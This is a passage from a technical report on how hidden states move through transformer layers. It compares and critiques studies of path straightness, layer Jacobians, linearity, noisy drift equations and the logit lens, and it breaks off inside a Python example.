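and then divided the variance of these values by the square of their average. A result of 0 means that every layer lengthens the vector by the same factor. If the values were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the result would be 0.67.

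The change in a hidden state's length determines little about the size of the step. Suppose a layer lengthens the vector by 13 percent, about the average growth per layer that the previous section used for GPT-2. If the layer adds a vector in the direction of the hidden state, the added vector is 13 percent as long as the state. If the added vector is at a right angle to the state, it must be 53 percent as long, so the step is about four times as large for the same growth.

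Shibata and colleagues found displacements below 0.1 in most middle layers, which correspond to turns of less than 37 degrees between neighboring states. This is a loose limit, since a turn of 37 degrees requires a step at least 60 percent as long as the state. The jump at the last layer was present even in a version of Llama trained to predict the next word from middle layers as well as the last one.

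### Do successive layers respond in the same directions?

For small changes around a given input, a layer behaves almost like a matrix. We could find that matrix for GPT-2 by nudging one coordinate of a hidden state, recording how all 768 coordinates of the layer's output change, and repeating this for every coordinate. The resulting 768 by 768 table of sensitivities is the Jacobian, the layer's local linear map. Like any matrix, it has a set of input directions, each with an output direction and a stretching factor called a singular value.

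Aubry and colleagues computed the Jacobian of what each layer adds, leaving out the copy of the input that passes through unchanged. They then tested whether different layers have the same strongest input and output directions. If $U'$ and $V'$ hold the top $K$ output and input directions of one layer, and $J$ is another layer's Jacobian with top singular values $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the coupling between the two is

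$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\lVert U'^{\top} J V' - \mathrm{diag}(s_1, \dots, s_K) \rVert}{s_1 + \dots + s_K}$$

Suppose one layer multiplies changes in the first coordinate by 3 and changes in the second by 1. Its coupling is 1 with a layer that does the same, but only 0.29 with a layer that multiplies changes in the first by 1 and changes in the second by 3.

For the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", layers 9 to 16 were coupled in trained models but not in untrained ones. Coupling grew throughout the training of two large Pythia models and was strongest between adjacent layers. Across the panel, coupling correlated more strongly with scores on standard tests ($R^2 = 0.8$) than the number of parameters, depth or width did. The researchers suggest that simpler paths may help models generalize. The correlation doesn't establish this, because better training could independently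 improve test scores and increase coupling.

The group also used coupling to explain the shape of the paths. If all layers had the same Jacobian $J$, and each output direction matched its input direction, the path would follow

$$h_{l+1} = (I + J)\,h_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A hidden state that started exactly along one of the shared directions would then move in a straight line and grow by a constant factor. Aubry and colleagues don't expect real paths to be perfectly straight, since a real starting point is a mixture of directions.

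This idealized model describes the measured paths poorly. If its growth factors lay between 1 and 2, consecutive steps would be at most 20 degrees apart, far less than the average score suggests. The equation is also flawed because a Jacobian describes how a layer's output changes, not the output itself. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward step both read a normalized copy of the same vector, so doubling the hidden state leaves the layer's contribution the same. Multiplying the Jacobian by the hidden state therefore gives zero, and the equation would predict that the layer does nothing.

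### Paths that are less direct than random ones

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compare a token's path through a transformer with the path of light through curved space. To test the analogy, they took 100 random sentences, picked one noun or verb from each and computed the straightness ratio of its path. For each word, they built 1,000 artificial paths with the same step lengths but random directions.

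| Model | Layers | Straightness ratio | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 3.29 | 2.39 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 6 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| MiniLM, small version | 6 | 3.47 | 2.40 |
| BERT, base version | 12 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| BERT, large version | 24 | 10.07 | 4.72 |

The real paths were less direct than random walks, so some of their steps must partly cancel. The same held when the researchers followed every word in the first paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The appendix describes every difference as statistically significant, but its results include an exception. In the 100 sentences, the small model DeBERTaV3 had a ratio 0.10 below the random value.

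These models are all encoders, which read a whole text in both directions at once, while GPT-2, OPT and Llama predict the next word. BERT also normalizes the hidden state itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalizes only a copy, so the difference between consecutive hidden states in BERT is not exactly what the layer added. The normalization also keeps the vectors from growing steadily, which leaves a path less room to move away from its start. This may explain much of the gap between the real and random paths.

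Counting turning angles below 80 or above 100 degrees can show that a path's directions aren't random, but not that the path curves. In DistilBERT, 89 of 500 angles were below 80 degrees and 70 were above 100, while the random paths had none outside that range. Di Sipio and colleagues add the two counts and treat a high total as evidence of curvature, but a perfectly straight path would have the highest possible total because all its angles would be below 80 degrees.

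A path can turn sharply in flat space, as a walk around a city block does. The researchers accept that they cannot observe the curvature of the space directly and use the paths as indirect evidence. Their baseline rules out random directions, but it doesn't compare a curved space with a flat one.

### A nearly linear map does not make a straight path

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well one matrix can turn the hidden states at one layer into those at the next. They collected the states of many tokens in a table $X$ for one layer and a table $Y$ for the next, subtracted the averages and scaled each table to a total length of 1. Their linearity score is

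$$1 - \min_A \lVert XA - Y \rVert^2$$

where $A$ can be any matrix. The score is 1 if a single matrix works perfectly for every token. It was about 0.99 in models from the GPT, OPT, Llama and other families.

Much of this follows from how little each layer changes the vector. Suppose a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state, at a right angle to it and in an unpredictable direction. A matrix that copies the state would still score 0.99, because the missing part accounts for only 1 percent of the squared length. Razzhigaev and colleagues give a similar explanation. When they scored only the difference between each layer's input and output, the score was much lower.

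A high linearity score is compatible with any path shape. Rotating a plane by 90 degrees four times moves a point from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). Each rotation is linear and has a score of 1, but the path ends where it began. A path can also be straight when its steps are nonlinear. If each layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector, the path is straight even if the multiple depends on the square of some coordinate, which no matrix can reproduce.

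A more realistic case is a hidden state of length 100 to which each layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to everything before it. Each layer almost copies its input, but the path turns by 90 degrees at every layer. The linearity score depends heavily on how large the steps are compared with the hidden state, while the turning angle depends only on their directions.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the linearity score fell on average during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, while Aubry and colleagues found that "linearity" rose. Both findings can hold because paths can become straighter while the function that moves hidden states from one layer to the next becomes harder to approximate with a matrix.

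The contributions of some layers are much closer to linear than those of others. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best matrix and constant shift to each feed-forward step and measured how much of the step's output this explained on held-out tokens. In GPT-2, the result ranged from 99.6 percent in the third layer to 22 percent in the ninth. Pythia-160M has the same depth, width and activation function, but its lowest value was 45 percent, in the second layer, and its highest was 99 percent, in the last.

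Whipp then put the fitted maps into the running models. Replacing the feed-forward step in GPT-2's second layer raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.1. The same replacement in Pythia-160M raised it by 63. So for GPT-2's second layer, the high fit reflects something about how the model works, not just the effect of a few large coordinates.

A linear fit to each layer's whole contribution also leaves a lot unexplained. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fitted one matrix per layer to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using the layer's contribution before the model adds it to the residual stream. The fitted matrices used many directions in the early layers, far fewer in the middle and more again toward the end. The middle layers were the least linear. According to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), these matrices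 explain only about 62 percent of the deeper layers' output.

### Rotation and stretching

In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts published exact Jacobians for three larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Unlike Aubry and colleagues, they included the copy of the input that each layer passes on. They used 1,000 text samples and gave each layer only the last token's hidden state. These Jacobians therefore describe how a layer responds to a token on its own, which may differ from how it responds to the same token in a sentence.

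The researchers computed the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian at each layer. A real eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates and scales vectors. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues were in complex pairs, and the researchers conclude that the models process information through rotation at every depth.

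That percentage is weak evidence for rotation. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are in complex pairs too. The count also includes pairs that barely rotate vectors, such as 1 ± 0.01i, which turns vectors in its plane by about half a degree.

Their measure of alignment is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions a layer responds to most strongly with the corresponding output directions. The value is 1 if the layer mostly stretches vectors along fixed directions, and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. Early layers therefore map the directions they respond to most strongly to new ones, while late layers mostly preserve them.

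Without the copied input, though, the alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so the late layers' own computations don't become pure stretching. The alignment rose with the copy included because the copy makes up a growing share of the Jacobian. This is probably partly because the hidden states grow. Normalization divides by the vector's length, so the same nudge to a longer vector has less effect on what a layer adds.

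Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to estimate how a small change at the start affects the final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 7 of 4,096 directions had a substantial effect. In OLMo, the number was about 326 before training and 42 afterward, so most of this narrowing is learned. The paths can still span more than seven dimensions, because this measure covers only the effect of small changes.

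The group found almost no match between the directions one layer writes in and those the next layer responds to most strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the match was 0.016, the same as chance. Layers can still be coupled in the sense that Aubry and colleagues use. If every layer read the first coordinate and wrote to the second, all the layers would have the same input and output directions, so their coupling would be perfect, but no layer would respond to what the previous one wrote. The path would be straight, with steps of constant length if the layers were identical. The exponential growth in the idealized model requires layers to write in the directions they read from, which they mostly don't do in these measurements.

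### The results side by side

To compare the two studies that measured straightness, we can convert both scores to directness, which is 100 percent for a straight path.

| Paths | Direct distance as a share of path length | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models in the survey by Aubry and colleagues, with all steps set to length 1 | 24% | 17% |
| The same kinds of models, untrained | 15% | 17% |
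| DistilBERT | 30% | 42% |
| BERT, base version | 19% | 29% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from average scores. The trained models in the survey fall on one side of the random value and the encoders on the other, but none of the paths is close to straight. In the base version of BERT, 96 percent of the turning angles were within 10 degrees of a right angle. The survey's average score is consistent with steps that are nearly perpendicular on average.

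Judging by the linearity scores and displacements, most layers change the vector's direction only moderately. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, layers therefore typically make small additions to a long vector, in nearly unrelated directions but with a slight common drift that develops during training. The evidence for this drift comes mostly from models with billions of parameters. Neither study reports a straightness score for OPT-125M or Llama-3.2-1B.

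## Can a simple equation predict the path?

Most layers make small additions to a long vector, with a slight drift in a common direction, so a short equation might predict where a hidden state goes next. Sarfati and colleagues published one in 2025, modeled on the physics of a particle drifting through a fluid as molecules collide with it. In August 2026, Quemy fitted a more flexible equation of the same type to two Pythia models and found that several of the earlier equation's assumptions don't hold.

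Both papers describe how a cloud of hidden states moves and changes shape between layers. Predicting where one text's hidden state will land in that cloud is harder, and there is much weaker evidence that a simple equation can do it.

### Thousands of paths in one bundle

Sarfati and colleagues cut *Walden* into 50-token chunks, ignoring sentence boundaries. They followed the last token of 3,000 to 14,000 of these chunks through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 355 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

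At each layer, the saved states form a cloud of points, and the group used singular value decomposition to find the cloud's axes. The first axis is the direction in which the points extend furthest from the origin, the second is the direction of greatest extent at right angles to the first, and so on for 1,024 axes. Each axis has a singular value proportional to the cloud's extent along it.

The paths form a bundle, and along some axes the whole bundle moves much further than the distance between one text and another. The singular values fall by several orders of magnitude from the first axis to the last, and the four leading axes turn only slightly from one layer to the next.

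To find out how many axes matter for the model's predictions, the group kept only the part of the hidden state along the leading axes after each layer. They compared the resulting word probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With 256 axes, the divergence was about 10 percent of that between predictions for unrelated texts. The leading axes change direction with depth, so no fixed set of 256 directions would work for the whole model. The group concluded that the paths follow a curved surface of about 256 dimensions.

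### Rotate, stretch and add noise

The equation predicts the state $\tau$ layers after layer $t$:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w(t,\tau)$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the cloud's axes at layer $t$, so multiplying by $R(t)^{\top}$ gives the state's coordinates along those axes. $\Lambda$ multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the later singular value to the earlier one. $R(t+\tau)$ then places the scaled coordinates on the later layer's axes, and $w$ is random noise.

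Suppose a cloud in two dimensions has axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) with singular values 4 and 2. At the next layer the axes are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with singular values 8 and 2. A state at (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1, which scale with the singular values to 6 and 1. On the new axes, that is 6 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 4.4). If the model puts the state at (4.0, 5.0), the difference, (−0.2, 0.6), counts as noise in the equation.

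Sarfati and colleagues found that these differences followed a bell curve centered on zero in each coordinate, with a variance that grew exponentially with depth:

$$w_i(t,\tau) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \alpha e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}\big), \qquad \alpha \approx 0.64,\quad \lambda \approx 0.18$$

The variance therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, or about 63-fold between layers 1 and 24. The typical size of the noise grows by about 9 percent per layer, close to the 11 percent that Dhor and Chen measured for the length of the hidden states in the smallest GPT-2. $\alpha$ is less certain. For Llama 2 7B, the paper gives $\alpha$ as −5.4, which can't be the scale of a variance and is presumably its logarithm. If the GPT-2 value is also a logarithm, the real scale is about 1.9.

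The noise takes only two numbers to describe, but the rest of the equation takes far more. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters, so the axes of all 24 layers take about 12.6 million numbers, which is still less than 4 percent of the model's parameters.

The group also wrote a version for continuous depth, called a Langevin equation after the physicist who described the motion of particles in a fluid this way:

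$$dx = \big[\dot R R^{\top} + R\,\dot S R^{\top}\big]\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}}\;dw$$

The dots stand for rates of change with depth, $S$ holds the logarithms of the singular values, and $dw$ is a tiny random change. The first term in the brackets rotates the state and the second stretches it. A matching Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density of the cloud changes, but solving it in 1,024 dimensions would take too much computation. The group instead simulated ten paths from each real position at layer 12 and followed them to layer 16. On the four leading axes, the simulated clouds closely matched the real ones.

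Predicting four layers ahead along the widest axes is an easy test of the noise, because the cloud is probably much wider than the noise there. The continuous version also adds too little noise. The noise accumulates along the path, reaching only $1 - e^{-0.18}$, or about a sixth, of the variance in the group's formula for a one-layer prediction, and about half for a four-layer prediction.

### Why the clouds match

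Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the predicted positions from the real ones. Its accuracy was 46 to 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it could barely separate the two.

Much of this agreement follows from how the equation is built. Singular value decomposition writes the table of states at layer $t$, with one column per text, as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. $U$ holds the axes, $\Sigma$ the singular values, and $V$ the relative position of each text along each axis. With primes for the later layer, the tables of predicted and real states are

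$$\text{predicted} = U'\Sigma'V^{\top}, \qquad \text{real} = U'\Sigma'V'^{\top}$$

The predicted and measured clouds have the same axes and the same singular values, so the predicted cloud has the right extent in every direction even if every text lands in the wrong place. The clouds would match just as well if we shuffled the text labels at the starting layer. The equation also requires the axes of the later layer, so it can't predict a layer whose cloud we haven't already measured.

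The prediction errors for individual texts are another reason for doubt. In a random walk, predictions get worse the further ahead they are made. But Sarfati and colleagues found that the error depended only on the layer being predicted, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 was no more accurate than from layer 5. This could happen if only the leading axes can be matched between layers. Many of the minor axes have similar extents, so their order can change from one layer to the next. A text's old position along them would then barely help predict its new one, and the error would depend only on the width of the later cloud. Comparing the errors with that width would test this explanation.

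The construction also conflicts with the assumed noise. If the predicted and real clouds both have a variance of 100 along some axis, adding independent noise with a variance of 10 to the predictions would raise their variance to 110, which is too high. The real errors must therefore partly offset the predicted positions, so they can't be independent of them.

The noise also can't be equally strong in every direction, although the formula assumes it is, because the typical error along an axis can't be more than twice the cloud's extent along it, and the extents differ by orders of magnitude. The group did find nearly the same error variance in almost every coordinate of the hidden state, but each coordinate mixes many axes, which can hide differences between the axes.

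### What the noise stands for

GPT-2 always follows the same path for the same prompt, so the noise represents what the equation leaves out, mainly the other tokens' hidden states and the nonlinear part of each layer's computation.

To measure how much of attention's contribution depends on other tokens, Dhor and Chen tried to predict what attention adds to a token from features of that token's own state. In a middle layer of the smallest GPT-2, these features explained only 8 percent of the variation, compared with 22 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 16 percent in Qwen3-8B. A better set of features might explain more, but probably no equation that uses only one token's state can predict most of attention's contribution.

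The part of a layer's update that the equation misses can affect the model's next-word prediction. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, replaced a layer's output with the prediction of a matrix fitted to the states nearest to each token's own state. The matrix had no access to the other tokens in the text. Yoo then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. In four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens with larger prediction errors had larger changes in these probabilities, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was only 0.32.

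Yoo takes these results as evidence that the important computation is in the part the matrix misses. The results are consistent with that, but random errors of different sizes would probably also produce a strong correlation, because larger errors usually disturb the output more. Replacing the real errors with random vectors of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

Two theoretical papers use similar equations, but their noise does not correspond to the errors of a prediction in a trained model. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) studies networks whose attention weights are drawn at random for each layer, as they are before training. Under suitable scaling, this randomness affects all tokens together. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) assumes a separate source of noise for each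 token and studies how training the feed-forward steps affects the final cloud. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fits an equation with drift and noise to real hidden states, but follows them from sentence to sentence in a generated text, not from layer to layer.

### Gibberish, untrained weights and other models

The equation's error pattern comes from training. When Sarfati and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium random weights in the baseline test described earlier, the errors no longer followed a bell curve. Their excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, was between 1 and 1.5, and their variance no longer depended only on the final layer.

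The shared path also depends mostly on the weights, since gibberish follows nearly the same path as *Walden*. The text determines the smaller differences between paths.

The group repeated the analysis on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.2 models. Llama-3.2-1B followed the same pattern except for the anomaly at its last layer. In all the models, the errors in the first few layers also differed from those expected. The match between the clouds is built in, so only the errors are informative here. They were again close to a bell curve and grew exponentially with depth, with the variance in Llama 2 7B growing by a factor of 1.31 per layer. *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a later conference talk by Liu, Sarfati and colleagues, describes distinct learning stages in these paths, but its abstract gives no measurements.

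### Fitting the steps directly

Quemy avoids the built-in match by fitting the equation to actual steps and testing it on steps that weren't part of the fit. The paths are the word averages described earlier, 25,268 of them in Pythia-160M, reduced to 16 shared axes. The equation for a word's state $z$ at layer $l$ is

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + a_l(z_l) + \sqrt{D_l(z_l)}\;\xi_l$$

The drift $a_l$ is the average push at a given position, $\xi_l$ is a fresh random draw, and $D_l$ sets the size and direction of the noise, which can both change with position. Like the 2025 equation, this equation uses only the current position, and each layer has its own drift and noise.

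Quemy compared a linear drift, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, with a quadratic one, which also uses the product of every pair of coordinates. Quemy fitted both on 80 percent of the words and tested them on the remaining 20 percent. The table shows how often the quadratic drift predicted better and the median share of the variation in the steps that each drift explained.

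| Model | Axes | Layers where quadratic did better | Quadratic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 12 of 12 | 73% | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 16 | 12 of 12 | 83% | 69% |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 12 of 12 | 84% | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 12 of 12 | 85% | 81% |
| Pythia-410M | 8 | 24 of 24 | 76% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 16 | 24 of 24 | 83% | 76% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 24 of 24 | 85% | 78% |
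| Pythia-410M | 64 | 9 of 24 | 79% | 79% |

The quadratic drift probably lost its advantage in the last row because there was too little data. With 64 axes, it has 2,145 coefficients for each output coordinate, and Pythia-410M had only 9,549 words for fitting them. When Quemy cut Pythia-160M's data to the same number of words, the quadratic drift had the advantage in only 4 of 12 layers.

A third method, which assumed no formula, predicted a word's step by averaging the steps of the 64 words with the nearest states. It beat the linear drift at 11 of 12 layers with 16 axes, but at only one layer with 64 axes, where the nearest words were much further away.

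The noise varied with direction. Quemy first modeled it as independent along each axis for both the linear drift and the nearest-neighbor method, and the nearest-neighbor method fitted the unseen steps better at all 12 layers. When Quemy allowed the noise to be correlated between axes for the linear drift only, the linear drift fitted better at 8 of the 12. So the choice of noise can matter more than the choice of drift, which is a problem for a formula that uses the same independent noise in every direction.

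### Why the steps look curved

Quemy found that most of the bend in the paths comes from reducing 768 dimensions to 16. The quadratic drift's clear advantage is therefore weaker evidence that the layers themselves bend the paths in a way no matrix can reproduce.

For example, suppose that every hidden state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, that $y$ happens to equal $x^2$ in the data, and that a layer adds $0.1y$ to $x$. This rule is linear. But if we record only $x$, the layer seems to add $0.1x^2$, and a quadratic formula fits better than any linear one because of how $x$ and $y$ are related in the data.

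To test for this effect, Quemy made artificial steps that were linear by design. Each step started from a real state, applied the best linear map in all 768 dimensions and added the prediction error of another, randomly chosen word. With the states reduced to 16 axes, the quadratic drift again beat the linear one at all 12 layers and kept 88 percent of its original margin. Quemy then replaced the real states with a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same average and spread. In such a cloud, the coordinates dropped by the reduction are on average linear functions of the 16 that are kept, and the quadratic drift beat the linear one at none of the 12 layers.

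In the full 768-dimensional space, the best linear map explained between 57 and 91 percent of the variation in the averaged steps, depending on the layer. A small neural network added between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points. Such a network misses some of the curvature, so Quemy added a known amount to artificial data, measured how much of it the network recovered and corrected the estimate. About 3 percent of the variation in the averaged steps was non-affine, meaning that no matrix plus constant could account for it.

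For 64,000 individual hidden states, the median was 17 percent, and it ranged from 2 to 25 percent across layers. Averaging over many contexts removes much of the curved part. The 2025 equation describes individual texts, so the 17 percent figure is more relevant to it.

For individual states, though, curvature accounts for less of the linear map's error than other factors do. At the layer where the map fit worst, it explained only 45 percent of the variation in the states' steps. Even if the non-affine share there were as high as 25 percent, another 30 percent would remain unexplained, probably in large part because of the other tokens.

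Whipp provides independent evidence that a quadratic formula doesn't describe well what the layers compute. Whipp added a limited set of products between coordinates to the best linear map for each feed-forward step in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a Llama-style model of the same size. The median gain across the 36 steps was less than one percentage point, and the largest, in the third layer of Pythia-160M, was 13 points. Steps that were further from linear didn't benefit more. The layers are nonlinear, but in a more complicated way than a few multiplications can describe.

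### Why simulated paths bunch together

A good equation should also simulate the whole path from the real starting state alone. Quemy started each test word from its real embedding average and applied the fitted equation 12 times, drawing new noise at each layer. In the middle of the model, the simulated words were spread 53 percent as widely as the real ones. The figure rose to 87 percent by the last layer before the final norm and dropped to about a quarter after it.

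The likely reason is that a real word's deviations from the predicted drift persist across layers. A word that deviates by 1 unit in the same direction at each of nine layers ends up 9 units from its predicted position. If the deviations had the same size but independent random signs, they would typically add up to only $\sqrt{9} = 3$ units. Fresh noise at each layer therefore spreads the words much less than persistent deviations do, even though each step looks right on its own.

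Quemy tested this by giving each simulated word one real word's full sequence of deviations. With the same drift and amount of noise per layer, the spread at the 11 layers before the final one was between 93 and 119 percent of the real value, compared with 45 to 91 percent for independent draws. After the final layer, the spread was still only about half of the real value.

This suggests that much of what looks like noise is information about the word. Words also keep roughly the same order in the cloud. When Quemy ranked them by how closely their states pointed in the cloud's average direction, the ranking at the embedding had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking at the end. An equation with a fixed term for each word could use this, but Quemy left it for future work. The 2025 equation also draws fresh noise throughout, and its four-layer simulations were too short to test the effect.

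### Do layers push states toward crowded regions?

In many physical systems, the drift and the noise balance. The drift pushes particles toward places where they are already dense, while random motion spreads them out again:

$$a(x) = D(x)\,\nabla \log p(x)$$

Here $p$ is the density of the particles, and $\nabla \log p$ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Some image generators remove noise from a picture by following this kind of direction. If transformer layers worked this way, each layer would move every state toward a more typical position.

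Quemy's density test, described earlier, found almost no movement toward higher density in individual hidden states. For the word averages, the alignment between a step and the direction of rising density was 0.008 lower than the alignment with a different word's direction, so there was effectively no relationship.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. For any valid $D$, the drift in the formula above must have a positive dot product with the direction of rising density everywhere. The dot product was positive for every point in Quemy's artificial systems that obeyed the formula, but for 48 percent of the words in Pythia-160M, and 49 percent after shuffling.

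One reason is that most of a step is a shift common to the whole cloud, which has nothing to do with a word's neighborhood. This shift accounted for a median of 76 percent of the steps' squared length. It could hide a weaker push toward dense regions, so Quemy subtracted it, but the remaining steps still showed no alignment with such a push. Words in sparse parts of the cloud also tended to stay there through all the layers, whereas a steady push toward dense regions would be expected to bring them in.

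The steps do resemble movement down some other landscape. Quemy fitted a smooth surface whose downhill direction matched the drift as closely as possible. Depending on the layer, it recovered between 55 and 96 percent of what the quadratic drift explained. The rest was rotation, which no landscape can produce, because a path that circles back to its starting point can't have gone downhill all the way. Some of this rotation is an effect of using 16 axes, since steps that were purely downhill in 768 dimensions still appeared to have a rotating part of up to 23 percent. Quemy hasn't identified what the landscape represents.

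The 2025 equation already included rotation, as its first term turns the state while its second stretches it. The density result therefore doesn't count against the equation, but it does rule out a tempting explanation of why the states move as they do.

### One matrix for all layers

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, November 2026) tests an even simpler equation, a single matrix fitted to all the layers of a model at once. The seven models tested include two of the small models in this report, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

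The method comes from an idea that Bernard Koopman published in 1931. A rule that is nonlinear in one quantity can be a simple multiplication in another. If each layer squared a number, turning 3 into 9 and then 81, its logarithm would double each time. Koopman methods look for functions of the state that behave this way. Kayal and Dashti tried a version with many nonlinear functions, but its best prediction error in Qwen2.5-3B was 64 percent of the length of the next state. Applying a matrix to the hidden state itself gave an error of 19 percent, so they used that instead. The failure of the nonlinear version is weak evidence that layers are linear, since flexible methods often do badly with many dimensions and few examples.

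The researchers ran 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU through each model and fitted one matrix per subject. In the median, the matrix explained 99.0 percent of the next state in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 99.3 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Like the linearity score in the previous section, this measure is lenient because most layers change the state only moderately. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the previous state gave an average error of 24.5 percent, against 19.0 percent for the matrix on the same five subjects. So the matrix captures something about the layers, but much less than one would expect from the 99 percent figure. The researchers don't describe measuring this error on separate test questions, so the matrix's advantage over copying could be smaller on new questions.

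The fit is also worse at both ends of the model. For the first layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix did slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros. It explained 35 percent of the state after the second layer and 73 percent after the last one, where the final norm may make prediction harder.

A single matrix for the whole model is probably too simple for GPT-2. When Dhor and Chen fitted one map to all the layers they analyzed in the smallest GPT-2, the error on unseen steps was 0.433, compared with 0.263 when each layer had its own map. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Their maps also took attention's output as an input, which gave them more information than an equation based only on the token's own state would have.

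Kayal and Dashti also found that the matrix depends on the subject. They used the 50 most important directions of each matrix as a fingerprint and matched each subject to the one with the most similar fingerprint. The match was in the same broad category, such as science or humanities, for 67 percent of subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 63 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 24 percent by chance. Fingerprints from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched each other at least 93 percent of the time. These fingerprints may reflect where the states for a subject lie more than how the layers move them. Kayal and Dashti didn't test this by comparing the fingerprints with each subject's average hidden state, which could distinguish the two.

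### What remains of the 2025 equation

The shared path is the best-supported finding. It appeared in all five trained models that Sarfati and colleagues tested, and gibberish followed nearly the same path. Stretching also has independent support. Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the hidden state's length to the features in their per-layer fits. In the smallest GPT-2, the largest growth factor from the fits was 1.137 per layer, compared with a measured growth in length of 1.111. The fitting procedure does not force these two numbers to agree.

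A linear rule is also a reasonable first approximation for average paths, where only about 3 percent of the variation in the steps requires a curve. Fitting a matrix to pairs of states from successive layers is a better way to get such a rule than the rotate-and-stretch formula, because it uses where each text actually went, while the formula uses only the shapes of the two clouds. Researchers can also test the fitted matrix on new texts.

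The simple equation models the noise incorrectly. The noise can't be equally strong in every direction or independent of the predicted position. Quemy's simulations also make it doubtful that real deviations are independent from layer to layer. Quemy's equation can't replace the simple one yet, because its simulated paths bunch together and the evidence for it covers only two Pythia models.

Sarfati and colleagues suggested that future models could use a small set of equations for the predictable part of the path and a neural network for the rest, which would carry the meaning of the text. That division may be less useful than it sounds, because the predictable part is mostly what all texts have in common. The equations would have to beat two simple alternatives on unseen texts: copying the previous state, and adding the average step for that layer to the previous state. If they couldn't,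 they would describe the bundle well but would not help predict an individual path.

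## What does each point on the path contribute to the next word?

The model turns only the last point of the path into word probabilities. Researchers study the earlier points by decoding them as if they were the last one, or by altering the path and checking how the predicted word changes.

### Decoding every point with the logit lens

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own final norm and embedding table to its intermediate hidden states and found that the resulting words often made sense. The blogger named the method the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*. "Logits" are the word scores before the model turns them into probabilities. If $W$ is the table with one row per vocabulary entry, the lens and the model compute

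$$\text{lens}_l = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l), \qquad \text{final scores} = W\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_l + f_l(h_l) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})\big)$$

The lens therefore gives the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

This example reuses the four-point path from the explanation of the shape measures. The model's vocabulary is "dog", "cat" and "bird", with the invented rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.1, 1.1), and its final norm is an RMSNorm with trained scales of 1.

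| Point | Hidden state | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 2.83 | 0 | 1.56 | dog |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 1.70 | 2.26 | 2.18 | cat |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 1.70 | 2.26 | 2.18 | cat |
| 3 | (9, 8) | 2.11 | 1.88 | 2.20 | bird |

The second layer doubles the vector, but the lens's output stays the same because the norm removes the change in scale. Without that layer, though, the path would have ended at (6, 4) and the top word would have been "dog". So a layer can affect the final word without changing the lens's output at that layer.

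The code below prints the top word at each of the 13 points of GPT-2's path for "Hello world". It uses the list `raw` from the section on recording because the library has already applied the final norm to its last entry, and this code would apply it again.

```python
head, norm = model.lm_head, model.transformer.ln_f
with torch.no_grad():
    for k, h in enumerate(raw):
        scores = head(norm(h[0, -1]))
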